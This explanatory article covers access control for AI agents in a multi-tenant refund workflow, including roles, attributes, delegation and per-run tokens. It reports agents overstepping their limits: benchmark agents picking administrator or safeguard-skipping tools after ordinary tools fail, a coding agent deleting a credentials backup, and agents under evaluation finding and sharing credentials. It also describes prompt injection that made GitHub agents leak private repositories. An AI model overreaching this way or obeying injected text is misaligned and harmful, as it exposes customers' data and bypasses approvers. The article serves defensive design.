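# Access control for AI agents and human users in a multi-tenant workflow system

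## Tenants, roles and policies: the background

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may do what, such as open a record, change it or start a payment. Authentication comes first and checks whether the requester is the person or program it claims to be. Both are decades old. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which actions to take, are new. Companies now let them work on live customer cases in the same software as their staff.

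Much of that software is a workflow system, which moves a case through a series of steps until someone closes it. For example, a clerk checks a complaint, then a manager approves the payment. A multi-tenant workflow system serves many customer organisations, called tenants, from one installation. The operator promises that no tenant will see another's data, although all of them use the same programs and often the same database. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use the term "complete isolation" for a system that separates its users into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. Tenants expect something close to that. Because they share an installation, the operator has to isolate them through checks in the software, and one missing check can break the isolation.

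A principal is anyone or anything that can hold rights in such a system. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If two clerks share one login, the log cannot show which of them opened a file. Both people and ordinary programs are principals. A nightly job that archives closed cases, for example, takes the same steps every night, and an engineer can read its code to find out what they are.

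Agents are a less predictable kind of principal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes them as receiving a task in ordinary language and carrying it out by calling tools in a loop. A tool may be a search function, a browser or a payment form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to treat agents as a separate problem. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project whose aims include letting access systems distinguish agent identities from human ones.

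### An invented refund system

In this invented example, a workflow system serves 40 tenants, each with 5,000 cases, for a total of 200,000. Each tenant also has 60 operating policies, the written rules its staff follow when handling cases. Each policy has 10 versions, which makes 600 policy versions per tenant and 24,000 in the whole system. Every tenant has the same five roles.

| Role | Holder | Work |
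|---|---|---|
| Tenant administrator | Person | Adds and removes the tenant's users and gives them roles |
| Policy editor | Person | Writes and publishes versions of the operating policies |
| Case handler | Person | Works on the tenant's cases and drafts refunds |
| Approver | Person | Releases or rejects a drafted refund |
| Case agent | Agent | Reads one case and drafts a refund for it |

A run is one execution of the workflow by the agent on one case, from start to finish. The agent reads the customer's complaint, consults the refund policy and drafts a refund, which an approver must release before any money is paid. Version 7 of the refund policy allows up to 200 euros, and version 8 allows up to 100. A customer who claims 150 euros therefore gets the full amount under version 7 but 100 euros under version 8, so the refund depends on which version the agent read.

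### Role-based access control

Most business software uses roles to decide who may do what. An administrator gives a clerk the role "case handler", and the rights come with it. When the clerk moves to another job, the administrator changes one role instead of dozens of individual rights. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an archived project page, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

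The core of the model is small. With "principals" in place of the original's "users", the definitions in Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, come down to three sets and two relations:

- $P$, the set of principals.
- $R$, the set of roles. A role is a job function, together with the authority and responsibility that go with it.
- $Q$, the set of permissions. A permission approves operations on objects, so it consists of pairs such as (read, case 3117).
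- $UA \subseteq P \times R$, the relation that assigns principals to roles.
- $PA \subseteq Q \times R$, the relation that assigns permissions to roles.

Both relations are many-to-many: a clerk can have several roles, and several roles can contain the same permission. To work, a principal opens a session $s$ and activates some or all of its assigned roles. The permissions available in that session are the union of what those roles carry:

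$$\text{perms}(s) = \bigcup_{r \,\in\, \text{roles}(s)} \{\, q \in Q : (q, r) \in PA \,\}$$

A request to read case 3117 succeeds if at least one active role carries a permission containing the pair (read, case 3117), and fails otherwise. Because the formula is a union, an extra role can add rights but never remove any. Ferraiolo and colleagues left out negative permissions, which are entries that take a right away.

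The model can also forbid combinations of roles. Under static separation of duty, an administrator names a set of roles and a number $n$, and the software blocks any assignment that would give a principal $n$ or more roles from the set. In the refund system, the set would be {case handler, case agent, approver} and $n$ would be 2, so that nobody who drafts refunds can also release them and fraud requires two parties acting together. Dynamic separation of duty is looser. It lets one person hold conflicting roles but not activate them at the same time, which suits a small office where the same people draft one day and approve the next.

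Ferraiolo and colleagues restricted "user" to human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". The algebra applies to such agents unchanged, but existing roles may not suit them because they were written with human users in mind.

A more immediate weakness of roles in a shared system is that they don't specify scope, meaning which records, tenant, amount or period a permission covers. "Case handler", for example, describes a job but doesn't identify a tenant. With roles alone, the only way to add scope is to create more roles. Five roles for each of 40 tenants makes 200, and a separate agent role for every case would make 200,000. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) call this "role explosion" in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*.

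Attribute-based access control decides each request from the attributes of the requester, the object and the circumstances, such as the time of day. One rule can then cover every tenant. For example, a case agent may read a case if the agent and the case belong to the same tenant and the case number is the one assigned to the run. Hu and colleagues treat role-based control as roughly a special case in which the only attribute is the role. They also separate the component that computes the decision from the enforcement point, which allows or refuses the request.

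NIST describes attribute-based control as easy to set up but potentially complex to manage. Its flexibility adds complexity because what a clerk can open depends on data that may change by the hour. The refund system uses roles for the job and attributes for the tenant and the case.

### Too much authority, and who gets to use it

Least privilege is the rule that each principal should hold only the permissions its job requires. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the main reason for it, which is that narrow rights limit the damage from an accidental error. The measure of success is a principal's reach, meaning everything its rights let it read, create or call. A case agent with a case handler's read rights can reach 5,000 cases, although its task needs only one.

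Narrow rights help against error and against a subtler failure, the confused deputy, in which an outsider induces a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it the right to write files in that directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost.

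The compiler had the right to access the billing file, though the user did not, so no step in this story was a break-in. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, with no means of keeping them apart. He also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. This matters to anyone who grants rights to agents, because a new permission can make a program unsafe even if its code doesn't change.

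His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to access the object named in it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, in order to change what the model does. In the refund system, a customer could end a complaint with an instruction to attach other customers' letters to the reply. An agent might follow that instruction, though a clerk would find it odd. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the problem arises because the underlying technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions,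 or mark which passages are data, but these measures add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. NCSC suggests viewing the attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", which puts the agent in the compiler's position.

Filtering out every external instruction would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often need to take direction from what they read. For example, an agent can't learn to use a tool unless the tool's documentation can change its behavior. They distinguish harmful direction from useful direction by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but add that current agents are poorly equipped to determine where text came from.

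### Two things called "policy"

In the literature on access control, "policy" means the rules that determine whether a request should succeed. Hu and colleagues use it this way throughout. In a refund department, the word means the document that sets out what customers get. Here, "access rule" refers to the first meaning and "operating policy" to the second. For example, "Only an approver may release a refund" is an access rule, and "Refunds for late delivery go up to 100 euros" is an operating policy.

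An access rule differs from a policy text like version 8 in what happens when someone disregards it. If the agent tries to release a refund, the software refuses. If the agent reads version 8 and drafts a 200-euro refund anyway, the text doesn't stop it. Somebody has to notice, or somebody must already have turned the 100-euro limit into an access rule on the amount. An access rule can also start as prose, since NIST's glossary entry *natural language policy* defines that term as human statements about managing and accessing an organisation's objects, which others can translate into rules a machine enforces.

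An operating policy is also an object in the system, so access rules determine who may read and edit it. The right to edit matters more when agents use these policies, because anyone who edits the refund policy influences every agent that reads it. Scoping policy reads means limiting which policies, and which versions of them, a principal can open. The case agent can do its work with the refund policy and has no evident need for the tenant's rules on fraud investigation, which a manipulated agent could leak to the people under investigation.

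Pinning a version ties a run to one exact version of an operating policy, and the agent cannot switch to another. Without a pin, a run could begin under version 7 and finish under version 8, and an approver reviewing a draft for 150 euros could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake. An agent that could choose the version might also pick 7 because the customer's letter asked for it.

### Why a person's role fits an agent badly

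The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it the role of the clerk whose work it takes over. The role already exists and contains the permissions the job requires, and the formal model allows the assignment. However, a role describes only part of what limits a clerk's actions.

The case handler role lets a clerk read all 5,000 of the tenant's cases. The role is this broad because nobody can predict which cases a clerk will have to pick up, and because the access has seldom done much harm. The clerk has no time to read them all, would be bored by most of them, and knows that a colleague might ask why a neighbour's file was open. $PA$ contains none of these restraints. Some systems explicitly rely on the clerk's judgment through what Saltzer and Schroeder call a prescript, a rule the user must follow before access, so that the user stops to consider whether the access is necessary.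 One example is a box where the user enters a reason. An agent can also fill in the box, but it may do so without considering whether the access is necessary.

A right that is harmless when a clerk uses it can be dangerous when an agent does, simply because the agent works faster. A clerk who opens a case every ten minutes needs about 104 eight-hour working days to get through 5,000 cases, and someone would probably question this before the clerk finished. An agent that opens one case per second needs 83 minutes. Booth and colleagues expect agents to steeply increase the scale and range of automated actions.

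A model receives both its instructions and a customer's complaint as text, so it may treat part of the complaint as an instruction. Fraudsters do persuade some clerks by letter, but clerks rarely confuse a customer's complaint with a manager's instructions. Roles written for clerks therefore include no protection against this mistake.

A designer also cannot list in advance everything an agent will try. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app's developer declares its permissions and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent has no fixed code of that sort, since it works out its steps as it goes. In their example, an agent is asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing more, but nobody can know this until the task arrives, and the next request may call for different rights.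 Booth and colleagues put an open question to the industry about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

The limit on which cases an agent can read has to be enforced by software that gives the same answer every time. Telling the agent to read only the case it is working on is worthwhile, but it is a weak control if the clerk's role still allows more. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a model-based guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. Over 5,000 runs with one such request in each, the guard would fail 50 times, and an attacker who can keep rewording a letter will succeed more often than that.

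People's roles also tend to be too broad. Hu and colleagues note that users accumulate privileges when nobody revokes the old ones. An agent that inherits a person's role therefore probably gets too much access, and it lacks the human habits that made that access tolerable.

An agent's needs are easier to predict in a workflow system than for the general-purpose agents that worry researchers most, which take open-ended requests. The workflow step fixes the task before the run starts, such as reading a case, consulting the refund policy and drafting one refund. A designer can therefore write most of the case agent's permissions in advance and limit its access to one case out of 5,000. Predicting what the agent will need remains an unsolved problem only for cases that do not follow the usual course.

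## How agents use access they do not need

Experiments published in 2026 show that agents often use access they do not need, even when nobody is attacking them and they could get the same result with less access. Limiting the case agent to one case out of 5,000 is therefore worth the work it takes.

### Three causes, one limit

An agent can do harm by mistake. For example, while working on case 3117, it might open case 3171 and copy a stranger's address into the reply. An outsider can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection. An agent can also pursue its assigned goal by means nobody wanted. For example, if the refund form returns an error, the agent might find an administrator's correction tool, write the refund into the payments table and close the case. The customer would get the money, but no approver would have seen the draft.

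An agent can achieve what a task asked for by means the user did not want, which is easy to mistake for error. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and one is a backup of login credentials. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the backup along with the junk. *Overeager Coding Agents* treats this as a problem of authorisation, not capability, because users rarely list what is off-limits and the agent has to guess.

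A reviewer reading the log afterwards may be unable to tell which cause was at work. The enforcement point doesn't need to know. It refuses a request to read case 3171 because the run belongs to case 3117, whether the agent misread a digit, followed a customer's instruction or thought the other file might help. If runs that go as intended do no damage, then

$$\text{expected damage per run} \;\le\; (p_{\text{error}} + p_{\text{injection}} + p_{\text{goal}}) \cdot D(A)$$

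where each $p$ is the chance that a run goes wrong in that way and $D(A)$ is the worst damage an agent with access $A$ can do. Training and filtering lower the probabilities, often only one of them at a time. Narrowing $A$ lowers $D(A)$ for all three causes, in the refund system from a leak of 5,000 cases to a leak of one. The limit does nothing about damage inside the agent's reach, so the agent can still draft the wrong amount for case 3117.

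### Choosing the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use more authority than a task needs. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including business, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task comes with six tools: three ordinary ones, and three that carry more authority, reach more data or skip a safeguard. Any one of the six can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a stronger tool. Two models and then human reviewers checked this.

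The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second call succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying every ordinary tool.

In one case, a user asked the agent, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent submitted the ordinary enrolment form and got a message saying that the service was temporarily unreachable and to retry. It then called an administrator's tool that forces the entry through without the usual checks, instead of retrying or trying the other two ordinary tools.

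Six of the eleven models tested did something like this in more than 30% of cases, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's overreach came after something had failed. It chose a stronger tool 5 times before trying any ordinary one, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two.

Most models overreached most often when the stronger tool gave administrator rights or skipped a validation step, and least often when it affected more users or systems than the task involved. Qwen3.5-397B's rate was 45.7% for tools that skipped safeguards and 13.1% for tools that widened the scope. In the refund system, the nearest equivalent of a tool that skips safeguards is one that pays out without an approver.

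In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They point out that agents commonly try each ordinary tool once and then turn to a stronger one, and that the benchmark does not count this as over-privileged, although a simple retry would have worked. This omission makes a large difference for some models. Kimi K2.5, for example, used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

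They also ran three small models with the induced failures switched off. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an early-use rate of 56.6% with failures. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% with or without failures, so not every model reacts to failure in this way. Llama-3.1-8B had scored 55.9% in the original study. Parkinson and colleagues used different tool orders and serving arrangements, and the discrepancy is a reason to treat any single percentage from this benchmark as rough. The five larger models ranked in the same order in both studies.

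### Instructions, labels and training

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to avoid unnecessary access. Yang and colleagues told models to prefer tools with minimal permissions and to retry at the same permission level before escalating. This reduced overreach in three small Qwen models, but the effect weakened once ordinary tools had failed.

Parkinson and colleagues also used that instruction, and tested whether it helps to show an agent how powerful each tool is. They labelled every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the labels. In control runs, labels in the same format gave only the tool's response time.

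The table shows their results as percentages of the 544 scenarios. "Early" means the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "any" means it used a stronger tool at any point in the five turns.

| Model | Early, no help | Early, instruction | Early, instruction and labels | Any, no help | Any, instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
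| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The aids reduced early use of stronger tools but did not solve the problem, as the last column shows. With both aids, five of the eight models still used an unnecessary stronger tool in more than a third of scenarios. Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they cut early use by 19.3 percentage points, but use after trying all the ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. Llama improved partly because it failed to finish some scenarios, often calling tools that did not exist after an error.

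The content of the labels mattered. Labels with an irrelevant number, the response time, did not lower early use on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%. On the small Qwen models, cost labels kept most of their benefit when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random values. Labels can therefore help even if some are wrong, but an agent may also follow a wrong label, so outsiders must not be able to edit them.

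Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.9% of the scenarios without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. In the study, this counts as not completing the task, but in a refund department it is quite a good outcome because a clerk can take over the case.

Retraining a model reduces over-privileged tool use more than an instruction does, at least on the kind of task used in training. Yang and colleagues first trained their models on worked examples of good tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each attempt. An attempt earned 1 point for finishing with only ordinary tools and 0.3 for escalating after trying all of them, and it lost 1 point for escalating sooner. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

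The gain from training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 of their own tasks, in which commands actually ran inside a sealed environment. On held-out tasks of that type, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, where lower is better, the trained model scored 45.0% and the untrained one 45.2%. With a least-privilege instruction, the trained model scored 37.9% and the untrained one 41.2%. After training on a further 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench, the model scored 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission checks but cannot replace them.

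### Newer models and written limits

Parkinson and colleagues tested no model newer than those in the original benchmark. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a different test, *FORTIS*, on ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FORTIS concerns skills, which are written procedures that tell an agent how to do a kind of task, within what limits and with which tools. For example, a skill might set out how to handle refunds for late deliveries.

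The first part of FORTIS has 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each, the model picks one of 20 skills, and the correct answer is the least powerful skill that can do the job. In the second part, with 1,543 requests, the model receives the right skill with its full text and picks from all the tools available in that field, either 56 or 62. Li and colleagues rank skills and tools on five levels of privilege, which they don't show to the model. They also made narrow tools require more details than broad ones, such as the exact folder, which can lead a model to choose the broad tools. Real software often has the same difference.

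Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% for choosing skills and from 45.2% to 66.6% for choosing tools. GPT-5.5 failed on 51.2% of skill choices and 62.5% of tool choices. When a broader tool was more convenient, every model failed on at least 75% of requests. Models went beyond what a skill allowed even though its text described the limits in plain language. Li and colleagues infer that software outside the model must enforce such limits.

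The failure figures include empty and unreadable answers, which pose no security risk. Excluding those, the share of over-privileged tool choices ranged from 43.8% to 61.2%. This is still high, partly because a set of tools counts as over-privileged if it contains even one tool outside the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.0% on this measure and 2.6% in the original ToolPrivBench study. The two tests differ too much to treat either number as the model's general rate of over-privileged tool choices.

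A single scale of privilege is also a simplification. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30 to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its business data, have no unique least-privileged choice, and the competing choices authorise different operations. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the separate operations a program can request) and one that reaches 11. A designer comparing two roles for the case agent should therefore count what each can reach rather than rely on a label such as "medium".

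### Where excess access decided the damage

All these experiments give the agent tools it doesn't need, and companies do the same in practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. Common permission systems add to the problem. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note in *PAuth* that OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access, typically authorises a kind of operation, such as transferring money, even when the user's task implies only one transfer of 100 dollars to one person.

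GitHub, a service where companies store program code in repositories, has a feature called Agentic Workflows that lets an agent do routine jobs, such as responding to issues posted about a project. On 7 July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed that an outsider with no account credentials could use text in a public issue to obtain data from private repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* reports that in Noma's demonstration, the agent read a file in a private test repository and posted its contents as a public comment.

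If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to publish, even if it had followed the injected instruction. GitHub's guidance already recommended least privilege, according to Expert Insights, whose headline calls the agent misconfigured. Making narrow access the default would be stronger protection, because administrators would not have to remember to choose it.

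Invariant Labs, another security company, had found a similar weakness in May 2025 in a popular connector between AI assistants and GitHub. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advised users to give an assistant access only to the repositories it needs. Researchers found both weaknesses, so the cases show what the access allowed, not how often criminals have exploited it. The refund system has the same three elements: text from outsiders in the complaint, private material in other customers' cases, and a way to send that material out in the reply. The agent needs to read the complaint and send the reply, but it does not need access to the other cases.

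### Will better models make narrow roles unnecessary?

Narrow roles take effort to write and sometimes block legitimate work, and some figures suggest that better models could make them unnecessary. Overreach rates on ToolPrivBench range from 64.9% for a small open model to 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never overreached in the benchmark's 76 business scenarios. The FORTIS results are also more encouraging than Li and colleagues suggest. They stress that GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. In tool choice, however, GPT-5.4 gave far more empty or unreadable answers and made fewer over-privileged choices, at 43.8% against 58.8%. The larger Claude and Gemini models also made fewer such choices than the smaller ones.

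The improvement is uneven and far from complete. GPT-5.5 made over-privileged tool choices in 47.9% of requests, slightly more than GPT-5.4. General safety training doesn't reliably help either, as refusing a harmful request seems to be a separate skill from choosing a tool with only the access a legitimate request needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

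Even at a rate of 2.6%, an agent would overreach in 130 of one tenant's 5,000 cases. The benchmark scenarios also contain no attacker. A model that chooses tools well on ordinary requests may still follow an instruction hidden in a complaint, and that risk has its own probability in the formula above.

Tests with simulated tools could overstate or understate how often agents overreach in real use. In ToolPrivBench every ordinary tool fails on its first call, which working business software doesn't do, so agents in real use probably overreach less often than the benchmark suggests. But the benchmark could also miss some overreach, because its runs last five turns at most and many stronger tools have names that include words like "admin" or "override", which could warn a careful model away. Because the tools are simulated, the tests can't show what damage would have followed. Tu and Tu's tasks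 had real effects within their sealed environment, and there untrained Qwen3.5-4B exceeded its authority in 4.6% of attempts, against 45.2% on ToolPrivBench. Different tasks and a least-privilege instruction account for some of that gap, and nobody has measured the rate in a live refund department. The case for narrow roles holds at any rate above zero, provided that broader access could do much more damage.

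The rest of the objection is that restricting access can make agents perform worse or cost more to run. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested twelve coding agents under company security rules and found that the effect on performance and expense varied by model. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a lead agent reviewing a disputed land boundary handed parts of the work to other agents. The untrained version gave them whole folders and completed four of five rounds, while a version trained to grant access precisely gave them individual files and completed all five. One task proves little, but it shows that narrower access doesn't always hurt performance.

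Agents are poor at setting their own access limits. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the file permissions for 120 tasks. Leading models often left out permissions the task required and, in the same answer, granted sensitive ones it didn't. With more reasoning time, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Results improved when a model first listed everything the task would need and then checked whether each entry was justified. A designer can use the same two steps for the case agent, with a person making the final decision on each permission.

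## Giving an agent its own identity and a share of a person's authority

A workflow system can give the case agent fewer rights than a clerk only if it can tell the two apart, which depends on how the agent logs in. The agent can borrow a person's login, use its own account, or work by delegation, keeping its own identity while acting on behalf of a named person. Delegation takes the most work to build, but it suits most refund runs best.

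### Three ways to log in

Suppose that Ana, a case handler, starts a refund run on case 3117.

| How the agent logs in | Who appears in the log | What the agent can reach | How to withdraw its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Ana | Everything Ana can, including 5,000 cases | Change Ana's password and end her sessions, which interrupts her work too |
| Its own account | The case agent | Everything the account can, whoever started the run | Disable the account, which stops every run |
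| Delegation | The case agent, acting for Ana | Only what both may do | Cancel the one run, end Ana's right to delegate, or disable the agent |

An agent can use Ana's login without any new software. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes handing personal and work credentials to agents as already common. If the agent drafts a 900-euro refund using her login, the log shows that Ana did it, and she cannot prove otherwise. NIST considers this a particular problem for payments and health records, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what. An agent that runs on Ana's computer under her user account causes the same confusion, even if she never shares a password.

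If the agent has its own account, the log records the agent but not Ana. Michael Scott, head of security at the software company Immuta, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that investigators can't learn who authorised access to sensitive data, or why, from a log that shows only that a service account (an account for a program) opened it. The account also needs enough rights to serve everyone who uses the agent, so a trainee who may not open complaints about injuries could ask the agent to summarise one, and the software would allow it. This is the same confused deputy problem, except that an employee gains access through the agent instead of an outsider.

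Teams in a hurry may also reuse an existing account. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that inherits a service account with broad rights. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, using permissions the account already had.

Disabling an agent's account is easy, but people can forget to do it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation. The risks it covers include accounts left behind after an agent is retired and dormant credentials that others can exploit. The article also mentions the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation found working credentials and shared access information with one another. Giving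 the case agent narrow rights is therefore not enough if it can find an administrator's key.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests that an agent doing a job for the business should run as itself, while an agent doing a task for one person should carry both identities and do only what both may do. He rules out borrowed logins. A refund run fits both descriptions, since Ana also works for the business. For the refund system, it is more useful to ask whether a person chose the case. If Ana chose it, her own right to see it should limit the agent, but if a timer triggered the selection, there is no such right to apply.

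### What a run may do

Under delegation, the software allows a request only if the agent's role, Ana's rights, the task and the tenant boundary all allow it. The requests that pass every test make up the run's effective permission, $E$, which is an intersection:

$$E = A \cap U \cap S \cap T$$

- $A$ is the set of permissions in the agent's role: here, reading cases, reading the refund policy and drafting refunds.
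- $U$ is the set of permissions Ana holds when the agent makes the request.
- $S$ is the task's scope: any operation on case 3117, and reading the refund policy.
- $T$ is the set of permissions on records that belong to Ana's tenant.

| Request | Agent's role | Ana's rights | Task | Tenant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read case 3117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft a refund on case 3117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
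| Read case 3171 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Close case 3117 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Release the refund on case 3117 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read another tenant's case 8840 | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |

The agent's role covers 200,000 cases and Ana's rights cover 5,000, but the run can read only one case. A person with more rights can't extend the run beyond the agent's role, so the agent could not release the refund even if an approver started the run.

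Ordinary role software adds active roles together by default, so a designer who activates Ana's role and the agent's role in the same session gets $A \cup U$, which is larger than either. The designer has to add the intersection as a separate check.

The tenant test guards against mistakes in the task's scope, though it looks redundant in the table, where the scope rules out most of the disallowed actions. If a faulty form starts the run on case 8840 instead of 3117, $S$ will include another tenant's case, but $U$ and $T$ will still exclude it.

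Ana's rights can also change during a run. If she moves to another department at noon and the software checked her rights only at the start, the agent will keep using rights she has lost. Checking $U$ at every request prevents this, but some runs will then stop halfway and need a clerk to finish them.

Delegation creates a problem for separation of duty, the rule that nobody may release a refund they drafted. Suppose Ana works in a small office where she drafts refunds one day and approves them the next. If she has an agent draft the refund for case 3117, the log would show the agent as the drafter. A check that compares only the drafter with the approver would let Ana release a refund she ordered herself. The check has to compare the approver with both names on the draft, the agent's and that of the person it acted for.

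### Runs that no person starts

Suppose the system also starts a run at 2 a.m. for each late-delivery complaint received the previous day. No person requests these runs, so $U$ has no value. One shortcut is to use Ana's rights because she set up the schedule, but the log would then wrongly record the runs as her work. Another is to drop $U$. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends that autonomous agents operate under their own service identity alone, with only the permissions their tasks need.

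Dropping a term from an intersection can only make the result larger or leave it unchanged. It also leaves the choice of cases to whoever can edit the schedule. A safer design replaces Ana's rights with a mandate, $M$, which is a recorded grant for this particular job:

$$E = A \cap M \cap S \cap T$$

Bradshaw recommends a bounded mandate and a named sponsor, a person who answers for the agent. In the refund system, the mandate could let the agent read the previous day's late-delivery complaints and draft refunds of up to 50 euros on them until 31 December. The head of case handling could be the sponsor. The software should refuse any mandate that contains a right the sponsor lacks, and suspend the mandate when the sponsor leaves, until someone else takes over. Suspension will sometimes stop the nightly runs because a manager changed jobs, but it prevents the agent from running for years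 with nobody responsible for it.

### A token for one run

The agent needs something to present with each request as proof of its rights. Programs usually present a token, a piece of data that a trusted service issued. Harness (2026), a company that sells software for building and deploying programs, describes tokens that last for a single run and carry a subset of the rights of a "parent", the person who triggered it. Applied to Ana's run, its procedure has five steps:

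1. The workflow requests a token for case 3117 with a list of permissions: read the case, read the refund policy and draft a refund. At Harness, the person who sets up the agent declares this list in advance, so the model doesn't choose it.
2. The issuing service checks each permission on the list against Ana's own rights. If she lacks one, the service refuses to create the token and names the missing permission.
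3. The service issues the token when the agent's step begins.
4. At each request, the server first makes its ordinary access check on Ana's rights. If the answer is yes, a filter then checks whether the request is on the token's list, and changes the answer to no if it isn't.
5. The service deletes the token when the run ends, usually after minutes. Harness sets a maximum of one day.

The check at the second step catches a badly written list before the agent acts, and the check at the fourth step catches any right that Ana has lost since then. If a run has to wait overnight for a missing document, the workflow should request a new token in the morning instead of extending the old one, so that the second step runs again.

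A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but doesn't prevent the theft. NIST points out that anyone who obtains a bearer token, a common kind, can use it. Thakker advises tying the token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. He also warns about refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. An agent that stores one alongside a short-lived token still has a long-lived secret.

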